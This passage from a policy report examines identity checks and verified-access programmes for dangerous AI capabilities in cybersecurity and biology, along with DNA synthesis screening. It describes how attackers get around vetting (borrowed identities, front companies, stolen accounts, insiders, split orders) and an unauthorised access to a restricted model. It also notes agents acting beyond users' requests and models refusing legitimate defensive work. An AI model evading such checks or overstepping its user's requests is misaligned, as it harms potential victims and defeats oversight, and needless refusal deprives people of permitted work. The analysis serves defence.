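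Banks also report far more suspicious activity than they used to, but this has not clearly led to more criminals being caught. American institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) examined the European Union, where reports per person rose by an average of almost 240% between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports tended to have more convictions, but the link disappeared when the researchers compared each country with itself and allowed for a general trend over time. They describe a "crying wolf" problem, in which banks afraid of fines for reporting too little overwhelm investigators with worthless reports. AI companies that fear blame for missing an attacker would have a similar incentive to over-report.

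KYC records look more useful once investigators have a suspect. Judge and Kashyap describe an American government survey in which 72% of staff at six law enforcement agencies said they had used banks' reports in existing investigations. Nazzari and Reuter also found evidence that the system helps the authorities pursue criminal enterprises. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the rules are clearly better than having none, but much of their evidence is about helping investigators and gives less support to the claim that the rules deter crime.

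Banks' experience is a mixed precedent for AI. Records that help police find a hacker are useful because the hacker might otherwise attack again, but they are much less useful after someone has released a pathogen. AI companies have one advantage over banks. Nazzari and Reuter's work, as summarised in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), stresses that handling launderers' money is often quite profitable for a bank. A malicious individual's subscription brings in very little, so an AI company has less reason to ignore misuse, though it could be more tempted to do so when a large customer resells access.

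### Lawful customers who lose service

Banks can respond to KYC rules by refusing to serve whole groups of lawful customers, a practice called *de-risking*. Checks cost money, and a bank can lose more by serving one criminal than it earns from many small accounts. Judge and Kashyap give the example of migrants who send money home to their families. Some banks stop dealing with certain countries, or make transfers so difficult that few people can complete them. Banks may also turn away people with little money, because their accounts don't earn enough to pay for the checks. The Global Anticorruption Blog adds that South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance because it couldn't comply with FATF's standards.

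An AI company would face the same calculation with a small laboratory in a poor country. The laboratory might pay a few hundred dollars a month, and someone at the company would need to read documents in an unfamiliar language and phone a regulator to confirm them. Refusing would be cheaper, even though the laboratory may be doing disease surveillance that protects everyone else.

Judge and Kashyap note that one benefit of letting each bank make its own decisions is that a person whom one bank wrongly refuses may find another. Users of the strongest AI models have far fewer suppliers to choose from.

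### An example with error rates

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent people when attackers are very rare. Suppose 1,000,000 users make dual-use requests, 100 of them are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of the malicious users and 2% of everyone else. It blocks 95 malicious users and about 20,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 200 of the people it blocks are malicious.

Now suppose the company also vets its users and lets those who pass skip the classifier. The vetting admits 90% of lawful users and 5% of malicious ones. About 100,000 lawful users still face the classifier, which wrongly blocks 2,000 of them. Five malicious users pass the vetting, and the classifier misses about five of the other 95. Compared with using the classifier alone, adding vetting reduces wrongful blocks by 18,000 but raises the number of malicious users who get help from 5 to about 10.

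Whether this is a good trade depends on how much damage the additional attackers do. The company avoids wrongly blocking about 3,800 lawful users for each extra malicious user it serves. If a wrongful block costs a lawful user $100 in lost work, vetting is worthwhile as long as the extra attacker does less than about $380,000 of damage on average. Many computer intrusions would do less damage than that, but the expected damage from a serious attempt to cause a pandemic would be far higher, even with a small chance of success.

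The result also depends on who applies and how well the vetting works. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Arrangement | Lawful users blocked | Malicious users served |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for everyone | 20,000 | 5 |
| Vetted users skip the classifier | 2,000 | 10 |
| The same, but only a tenth of lawful users apply | 18,200 | 10 |
| The same, but half of malicious users pass the vetting | 2,000 | 53 |
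| The same, but a stricter classifier for unvetted users catches 99% and wrongly blocks 10% | 10,000 | 6 |

There is a serious possibility that few legitimate users will apply. Most people with an occasional question about viruses won't bother, while an attacker has a strong reason to. In that case, the company takes on all of the extra risk for a tenth of the benefit.

A stricter classifier for unvetted users is more promising. It halves the original number of wrongful blocks and lets through only about one more attacker. The company can be this strict because most lawful users have passed vetting and no longer face the classifier's stricter setting. But no classifier for unvetted users can stop the five attackers who passed vetting. To stop them, the company has to keep some safeguards for vetted users, such as continued monitoring and a complete block on the most dangerous requests.

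*Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) examines the same trade-off at airports. It models a scheme in which passengers who pass a background check get lighter screening, and staff spend the time saved on everyone else. In one example, ordinary screening detects 60% of attackers. If half of all passengers are trusted and get half as much screening, detection falls to about 37% in the trusted line and rises to about 75% in the other. On those figures, the scheme catches more attackers overall unless about 39% or more of them get into the trusted line. Wrongly rejecting harmless applicants also reduces security, because it leaves staff less time to screen each passenger outside the trusted line.

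According to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), the benefit depends on high participation and on putting the saved resources into screening other passengers. The effect may be small in practice. Schneier's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016) reports an analysis of the American scheme that found a gain in risk reduction of perhaps up to 1% under most realistic assumptions, and a loss of about 0.1% under the worst. The main benefit to most passengers is a shorter queue, and the equivalent for AI users is fewer refusals.

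### How people get around the checks

Jackson and colleagues consider three ways for attackers to exploit a trusted group, all of which apply to AI. Attackers can get approved themselves, they can trick or force an approved person into helping, or an approved person can become an attacker.

Someone who wants approval may borrow an identity. A friend, or a stranger who needs money, can pass every document test with their own genuine passport, take the selfie and hand over the account. The supplier can repeat the selfie later or tie the account to one device, but the friend may be willing to help with those checks too.

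A front company provides a false affiliation and can be easy to set up. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* describes an experiment in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as various customers who wanted to stay anonymous and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms that create companies for clients. In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't demand proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identifying documents at all. A new company can be ready within days or even hours, often for less than a few thousand dollars. An AI supplier that checks only whether a company exists would therefore learn little. A record of past clients, or a telephone call to one of them, is harder to fake.

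Attackers can skip vetting by using someone else's access, as the man who breached 14 companies did. Vetting the account's real owner more thoroughly would not stop them, but stronger login security or alerts about sudden changes in account activity might.

Insiders are harder to detect because their requests may look like their normal work. They passed vetting before their intentions changed, or before a criminal threatened or bribed them. A supplier can ask that a second person approve the riskiest tasks, though this also slows down honest staff.

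Resellers cause a different problem, because the supplier's customer is a company and the users are that company's customers. Banks have the same problem in correspondent banking, which the Bank for International Settlements describes as one bank providing services to another. The first bank may never meet the people whose money it moves. OpenAI warns that it may know less about who users are and what they want when they reach its models through other companies' platforms. It can require those companies to run the checks, but then its safeguards are only as good as the most careless reseller's. Careless resellers also make it easier to open many false accounts, for instance to copy a model.

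### Privacy, anonymity and missing documents

KYC checks link a person's real name to a record of what they asked an AI model. These conversations can reveal illnesses, unpublished research or weak points in an employer's network, so leaking them could do more harm than leaking a list of payments.

Finance also shows that confidential reports about customers can leak. In 2020, reporters obtained more than 2,500 documents from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, most of them confidential reports of suspicious activity. The leak exposed failings at five of the world's largest banks, but according to Judge and Kashyap it also raised doubts about whether the authorities could keep such reports secret. The reports may name people who did nothing wrong and don't know they were reported.

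Anthropic reduces the risk by having an outside company, Persona, collect and hold the photographs of users' documents. Anthropic promises not to use the data to train models or for marketing. It can look at the photographs when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems, so a thief who broke into one company would not get both the passports and the conversations. But OpenAI has also used Persona, for its cybersecurity programme. A breach at Persona could therefore expose people who work in security at many organisations, and foreign spies would find a list of them valuable.

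Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident may need help securing a phone against their own government, and a researcher may want to report a flaw in the software of a company that threatens to sue. Promises to keep their data private can only partly reassure them, because Anthropic, like other companies, will hand over information when the law requires it.

Some people are willing to identify themselves but lack an accepted document. Anthropic accepts original, physical photo IDs from most countries, but not expired documents, temporary paper IDs, student cards or driving licences stored on a phone. A refugee, or someone waiting for a replacement licence, could fail the check without having done anything suspicious.

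Appeals matter most for these people. Banks often close accounts with little or no explanation, which Judge and Kashyap say makes it almost impossible to appeal. Anthropic lets users retry verification, ask for help if it fails and appeal against a ban. *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, by the consulting firm Forrester, predicts that Anthropic will find it hard to defend the fairness of its appeals to so many users. An appeal is also hard to win if the company won't say why it became suspicious, but a full explanation could teach attackers what to avoid.

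### Asking for less

One reply to these objections is to check fewer people. FATF's standard lets banks use simpler checks where the risk is low, for example by verifying identity only after transactions pass a certain value. AI companies similarly let everyone ask ordinary questions. Judge and Kashyap recommend that where several methods would work, the authorities choose the one that least harms civil liberties and access. A university or professional body could vouch for people without accepted documents, though it would then need to be accountable for its mistakes.

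Another, more technical reply is to use a *privacy-preserving credential*, which lets a person prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. For example, a professional body checks a security tester's documents once and issues a digitally signed credential. The tester uses it to prove to an AI company that they are qualified, without giving a name. Cryptography can also give the tester a different permanent pseudonym at each company. If the tester breaks the rules, the company can ban the pseudonym and the tester can't simply sign up again, but two companies can't track the tester by comparing pseudonyms.

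Complete anonymity would make it hard to punish serious misuse. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal about responsibility for AI agents, would have each agent present a credential that identifies a registered legal entity. Businesses dealing with the agent would not normally learn which human was behind the entity, but investigators could demand the name. An AI company could apply the same compromise to its users, with an outside body holding their names and releasing one only under a court order.

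Such a system would still depend on trust in whoever holds the names. It wouldn't protect a dissident from a government that could order the holder to reveal the names. People can lend their credentials or have them stolen, and those without identity documents would struggle to get one. A credential also doesn't hide what users write about themselves.

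## Verified-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give vetted users access to AI capabilities that they withhold from the public. The largest programmes cover cybersecurity. Some programmes require more than proof of identity, such as professional certificates, client references and rules about which devices staff may use.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic picked about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

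The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, though SiliconANGLE cites a report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

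Some organisations outside the programme also benefited. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that large American banks passed findings on to smaller banks that had no access. At first, partners could not share their findings outside the programme, but Anthropic later let them tell regulators, software maintainers and the public, provided they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

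Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security professionals. On 6 October it merged the two programmes and divided access into three tiers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The middle tier is named after red teams, groups that simulate attacks to test an organisation's defences. The table is based on Anthropic's help page.

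| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
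| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence required | Verified identity or business, a description of the security work, basic account security | Also a record of testing work, staff background checks and company-controlled devices | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
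| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Prohibited | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

All three tiers include the Mythos models. The tiers differ in how much the safeguards allow, and approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A verified penetration tester who asks about biological viruses faces the same biology restrictions as anyone else.

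*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of the tiers. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated attack operations and five attempts at each. With the public's safeguards on, the system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Defense Access isn't meant for attacks, so most of those blocks were correct. But the four successes mean that someone with this tier, the easiest to obtain, could occasionally complete a multi-stage attack.

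### Records, clients and the US government

Anthropic normally requires participants in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without this data retention. The exemption protects confidential work but makes Anthropic more dependent on having vetted the organisation well. Anthropic also plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control.

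Approval initially covers only independent bug bounty research and work on an organisation's own systems. A company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the applicant's staff operate the model and give customers only finished work. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, which rules out the simplest form of reselling.

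The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic's help page doesn't name the agency involved or say whether it can veto an applicant. Glasswing members skipped this step for the models they already used, because Anthropic moved them into the top tier without a new review.

### A small testing firm applies

A penetration-testing firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' networks needs Red Team Access, which Anthropic offers only through its Enterprise plan or API. A five-person firm on the cheaper Team plan would have to open a different kind of account first.

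An administrator then completes the identity and business checks. The firm must also show that it does security testing. The quickest way is to provide one recognised proof in the firm's own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

Suppose it has neither. It can still qualify if it meets four conditions:

- its business registration is at least a year old;
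- it has public information about its testing services;
- at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security;
- it can supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The firm must also attest that it has security controls including phishing-resistant logins, devices that the organisation controls, and background checks on staff.

A competent firm could fail to qualify for the higher tier for several reasons. Its founders may have 20 years' experience but a company registered only ten months ago. It may have one certified tester and four good ones without certificates, or rely on freelancers who use their own laptops. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough evidence. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access can use it while waiting for a decision on the higher tier. A rejected firm can apply again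 after seven days.

Once it has Red Team Access, the firm can attack its own systems but can't use Claude for clients. To do that, it must register its testing as a managed service, explain who operates the model and what customers receive, and have a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. Once approved, the firm can test clients' systems with their permission, and its staff must review the results before handing them over. It can add only colleagues who belong to the team named in its application. The system still blocks actions that could cause widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware, even if a client asks for a realistic exercise.

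These conditions make it harder to use a front company. A criminal would have to wait a year after registering one, or buy an older company, and find two certified testers willing to take part. The checks on whether a firm has permission for each job are weaker. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the published list of conditions for testing firms doesn't include that step. A firm with a genuine record could therefore pass and later attack a company that never hired it. Anthropic would have to detect this from the firm's activity.

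### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it piloted in February 2026. In April, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August.

Trusted Access now provides the rules for a wider programme called Daybreak. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, Daybreak also includes an agent that finds and helps repair flaws, a project to fix open-source software, and a scheme that lets approved companies such as Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products.

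OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models for defensive work, without the separate filters that screen the public's requests. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models, which can help develop exploits and test security. Both individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. A bug bounty hunter working alone could therefore get help from OpenAI that Anthropic reserves for organisations.

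OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or linking several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training still led it to refuse. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied when a user asked for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies. A security tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could also use it to take over someone's accounts.

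Red users benefit mainly from the model's willingness to help, and only partly from greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws and on the standard version of a harder exploit test.

OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring and legal statements from users. Since 1 September, it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

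Verifying users doesn't remove every risk, because an AI agent can do things its user never asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to run these models in isolated environments, specify which systems they may access, and have risky actions reviewed automatically before the agent takes them.

### GPT-Rosalind

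OpenAI's main restricted programme in biology provides access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for analysing molecules, proteins, genes and the mechanisms of disease. OpenAI introduced the model in April 2026. Companies can use it in approved research after what OpenAI calls a governance review, and government and public-health teams can request access for research and preparedness.

In late May, OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which provides the model to vetted developers and government partners working on biological threats. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use for work such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling, and developing vaccines and other medical countermeasures. The blog post *OpenAI Opens Free Access to GPT-Rosalind Biodefense Model* (2026) lists verified academic, non-profit and government laboratories, and small biotech start-ups, as potential beneficiaries.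 Without free use, a public laboratory that passed every check might be unable to afford the model.

A biology programme is harder to base on permission than a cybersecurity programme. A network's owner can authorise someone to attack it, and the supplier can ask to see the contract, but no person or organisation can consent for everyone whom an escaped pathogen might infect. The supplier of a biology programme therefore has to rely more on the purpose of the work, the laboratory's safety arrangements and the applicant's record.

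### Google's Fairwind Program

Google has a similar programme for cybersecurity. In July 2026 it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and repairs software flaws, to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria.

The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September, with more than 650 partners and a newer model, according to ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026). Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners can analyse malware or simulate attacks for defence and academic research. They can give access only to their internal security teams, must track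 how those employees use that access, and can't share or sell it.

### Hand-picked partners or published criteria

Anthropic began Glasswing by choosing organisations it considered especially important, while OpenAI wanted Trusted Access to use objective criteria that anyone could try to meet. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios.

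Hand-picking partners makes most sense when a model is new and its safeguards are unreliable. In June, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A supplier can watch 50 partners more closely than 50,000. It can also start with widely used software, where one repair protects millions of people who never use the model.

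The method becomes less fair and less useful as more defenders need help. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, describes the original programme as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Such companies already have large security teams, and an organisation that Anthropic overlooked had no obvious way to prove it should be included. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, but it had 200 partners, at most about a thousandth of that number.

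Published criteria let applicants see what their applications lack and correct it. They also make it easier to notice when a supplier treats similar applicants differently. But they show attackers what to fake, and they can favour people with certificates over skilled people without them. If the criteria are strict enough, only large organisations will meet them.

OpenAI's criteria for access to Daybreak leave room for judgement. According to its help page, OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A famous security company will find that easier to show than a town's water utility, even though the utility may need the help more.

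Anthropic has moved towards published criteria. Its October rules list what each type of applicant must provide, though meeting the description doesn't guarantee approval. The most permissive tier still reflects Anthropic's earlier choice of partners, since existing partners entered it automatically while newcomers have to justify their need.

It is probably best to hand-pick the first users of a dangerous new model and switch to published criteria soon afterwards. The first users should have to meet those criteria too. Otherwise they would keep an advantage that came from a temporary judgement about who needed help first.

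### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 in its own scans of open-source software between April and October. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 had so far been rated critical or high severity.

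*Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) notes that the partner figures come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, but that is its own extrapolation. Fewer than half of the partners reported how many flaws they had patched, so nobody outside the programme can calculate an overall repair rate.

Outsiders can check the open-source scans more closely because Anthropic publishes a running record of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used that record to criticise the project. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared its figures with Anthropic's dashboard, dated 2 November:

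| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings in total, including unchecked ones | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patched and also marked "fixed" in Anthropic's record | 217 |

VulnCheck emphasises the 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, about 0.6%. This figure makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because most of the findings had never reached them. There were 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or about one for every eight, which is still low. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic's record gained nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, but only 15 more were marked as fixed.

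Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were real. Cornelißen notes that this figure covers only about a sixth of all findings, and that duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix still count as real. The results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) states that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck counts 34 published reports. By early November, curl had rejected 19 of these as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. One project can't establish the overall error rate, but false reports take time from the people who repair real flaws.

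By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It began offering open-source projects a scanner whose results they could sort themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings. This speeds up reporting by moving some checking to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that month that the project hadn't "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

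VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the CVE list to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But Glasswing's purpose was to find flaws before attackers could use them, so the low number could also be a sign of success.

OpenAI reported that it had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined, both in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It said the model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let intruders gain greater control. Google fixed the Chrome problem, and OpenAI said in August that it was still working with others to disclose and repair the rest.

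These results are good evidence that advanced models help defenders find flaws. They are weaker evidence for restricting access, because defenders could have found the same flaws with models open to everyone. Restricting access helps only if defenders repair their systems before attackers get comparable tools, so the slow pace of repairs is the most worrying result.

### Wrongful blocks and slow reviews

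Cyber defenders complain that the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work.

Approval doesn't always prevent refusals. Security researchers with access to OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, told the company that it kept refusing their requests. The model completed only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test, so vetted users could still expect frequent refusals on advanced work. Anthropic also warns approved users that its safeguards may block work their tier allows.

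Reviews can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon under Anthropic's earlier programme. Penetration testers now wait longer because high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. A firm with a test booked for next week may have to use another tool or postpone the job, while an attacker who has stolen an approved account can skip the review.

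### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A small group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes them as members of a private online forum who kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

The group that gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model apparently needed little technical skill. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI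 model* reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

The incident caused no reported attacks, but it showed that vetting customers isn't enough. Although Anthropic had limited the model to about 50 organisations, it still had to trust the contractors who had access. The October rules on devices, passwords and background checks apply to organisations that join the programme. To prevent a similar incident, Anthropic would have to hold its own contractors to rules at least as strict.

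## Controls on materials, laboratory services and computing power

Even if a developer guards its own model well, someone may get similar help from another model or already have the skill. Governments and suppliers can therefore also control the other things a skilled person would need. An AI model can explain how scientists rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence, but it can't provide the DNA. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, describes obtaining synthetic DNA as the point "where digital ideas become physical reality", and argues that suppliers should check for harmful orders at that point.

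These controls apply however the buyer learned what to do, whether the buyer is a beginner with a jailbroken chatbot or a trained scientist like those in Aum Shinrikyo. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to legislators, accordingly says that support for checking DNA orders doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with leaders of companies that make DNA. Both groups have an interest in the outcome. The AI companies would share the burden of preventing misuse with another industry, and DNA companies that already check their orders would no longer compete with rivals that save money by not checking.

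### What makes an input controllable

An input is easiest to control if few companies supply it, someone has to deliver it physically, and buyers have no easy substitute. A government can inspect every supplier if there are only a few. Physical delivery gives the supplier an address and some time to refuse the order. If there is an easy substitute, a restriction may only lead attackers to buy that instead.

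IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, describes a comparison of more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, in which synthetic DNA looked the most promising. Restricting the standard broth for growing bacteria would achieve little because hobbyists make their own. Restricting specialised laboratory mice would fail because an attacker could choose a pathogen that doesn't require them. Long pieces of DNA are much harder to make at home than broth. Only about 200 companies sell them, and roughly 70% of those companies are in the United States, China and the European Union. A supplier can also learn more from a DNA order than from an order for pipettes, because it can read the sequence.

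Hacking has few inputs like this. In RAND's test of novices' prompts, the agent needed a computer, a connection to the target and less than $20. An attacker can rent servers from many companies or use machines that other criminals have hijacked, and doesn't need anything delivered. The capable model is often the hardest input to replace, so access restrictions in cybersecurity focus on it.

| Input | Suppliers | Physical delivery | Substitutes |
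|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-length DNA | About 200 | Yes, unless the buyer has a synthesis machine | Few, though a live pathogen may make it unnecessary |
| Broth for growing bacteria | Many | Yes | Homemade broth |
| Computing power to train a leading model | Few | No, but it requires a large data centre | Buying the chips |
| Computing power to run a finished model | Many | No | The user's own computer, for smaller models |
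| Hacking software | Many | No | An AI agent can write it |

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A customer sends a DNA supplier a sequence as a string of letters, and the supplier makes and posts the DNA. A careful supplier first runs *sequence screening*, in which software compares the order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the US government's 2024 framework counted a stretch of DNA as a "sequence of concern" if its best match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the identical stretch also occurred in an unregulated organism. Without that exception, suppliers would flag many harmless orders, because related organisms share much of their DNA.

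Legitimate buyers such as vaccine developers also order pathogen genes, so after a match the supplier does *customer screening*, a form of KYC check. The supplier looks at the buyer's employer and publications, checks sanctions lists, and decides whether the order fits the buyer's work. It then ships the DNA, asks for more information, or refuses the order and perhaps reports the buyer.

DNA suppliers have better tools for judging sequences than for judging customers. Edward You represented the FBI when the government wrote its first guidance for these companies. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the officials and scientists involved listed dangerous sequences but did much less to work out what customers intended.

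Customer screening also costs more than sequence screening. Suppliers can get sequence-screening software free, but IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, or 7% to 20% of the price of a typical gene-length order. With AI assistance, the review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

Companies began screening orders voluntarily. In 2006, a Guardian reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022). Five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. Its members now include major Chinese companies such as BGI. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The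 true number is probably higher, because some of the others may screen without advertising it.

### Gaps in the checks

The simplest way to avoid screening is to find a DNA supplier that doesn't do it. Sentinel Bio's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their shared office without being asked any questions. A supplier that skips the checks saves money and can ship sooner, while careful screening mostly benefits people who never buy DNA.

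Consortium members can miss dangerous orders too. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation without a laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, shipped fragments that would have been enough to reconstruct the genome. Turning such fragments into a working virus would still take considerable skill. A 2025 study also found inadequate screening. IFP reports heated debate over the study's methods but says several unpublished tests supported its general conclusion. Outsiders can't check those tests because the results remain private, partly to avoid helping attackers.

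A short DNA fragment contains less information than a whole gene, so software is less reliable at detecting whether it is dangerous. Up to five times as many companies make short fragments as make gene-length DNA. A buyer can also split an order so that no supplier sees the whole project, much as an AI user can split a harmful request across several conversations. Suppliers would have to compare orders to catch this, which is difficult when they compete and their customers want to keep research secret. Work on a shared clearinghouse has only begun.

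Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make their own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. Few laboratories have them so far, but the machines are becoming capable of making longer sequences. Manufacturers could build in a check that runs before each job. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography could make this work even on machines with no internet connection, and calls for security certification. Building the check into new machines would be much easier than adding it to thousands already in use.

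Even complete screening would leave other routes to a pathogen. Someone who already has a live sample doesn't need to order the whole genome and may only have to modify the sample. Sentinel Bio's research therefore identified live pathogens as a comparably important point of control.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software has mostly looked for resemblance to known threats. This method can miss proteins designed with AI tools, which can propose a very different sequence that may still do the same thing as a known threat. According to IFP, a 2025 study in *Science* found that tools from around 2023 could already redesign dangerous proteins in ways that screening software missed.

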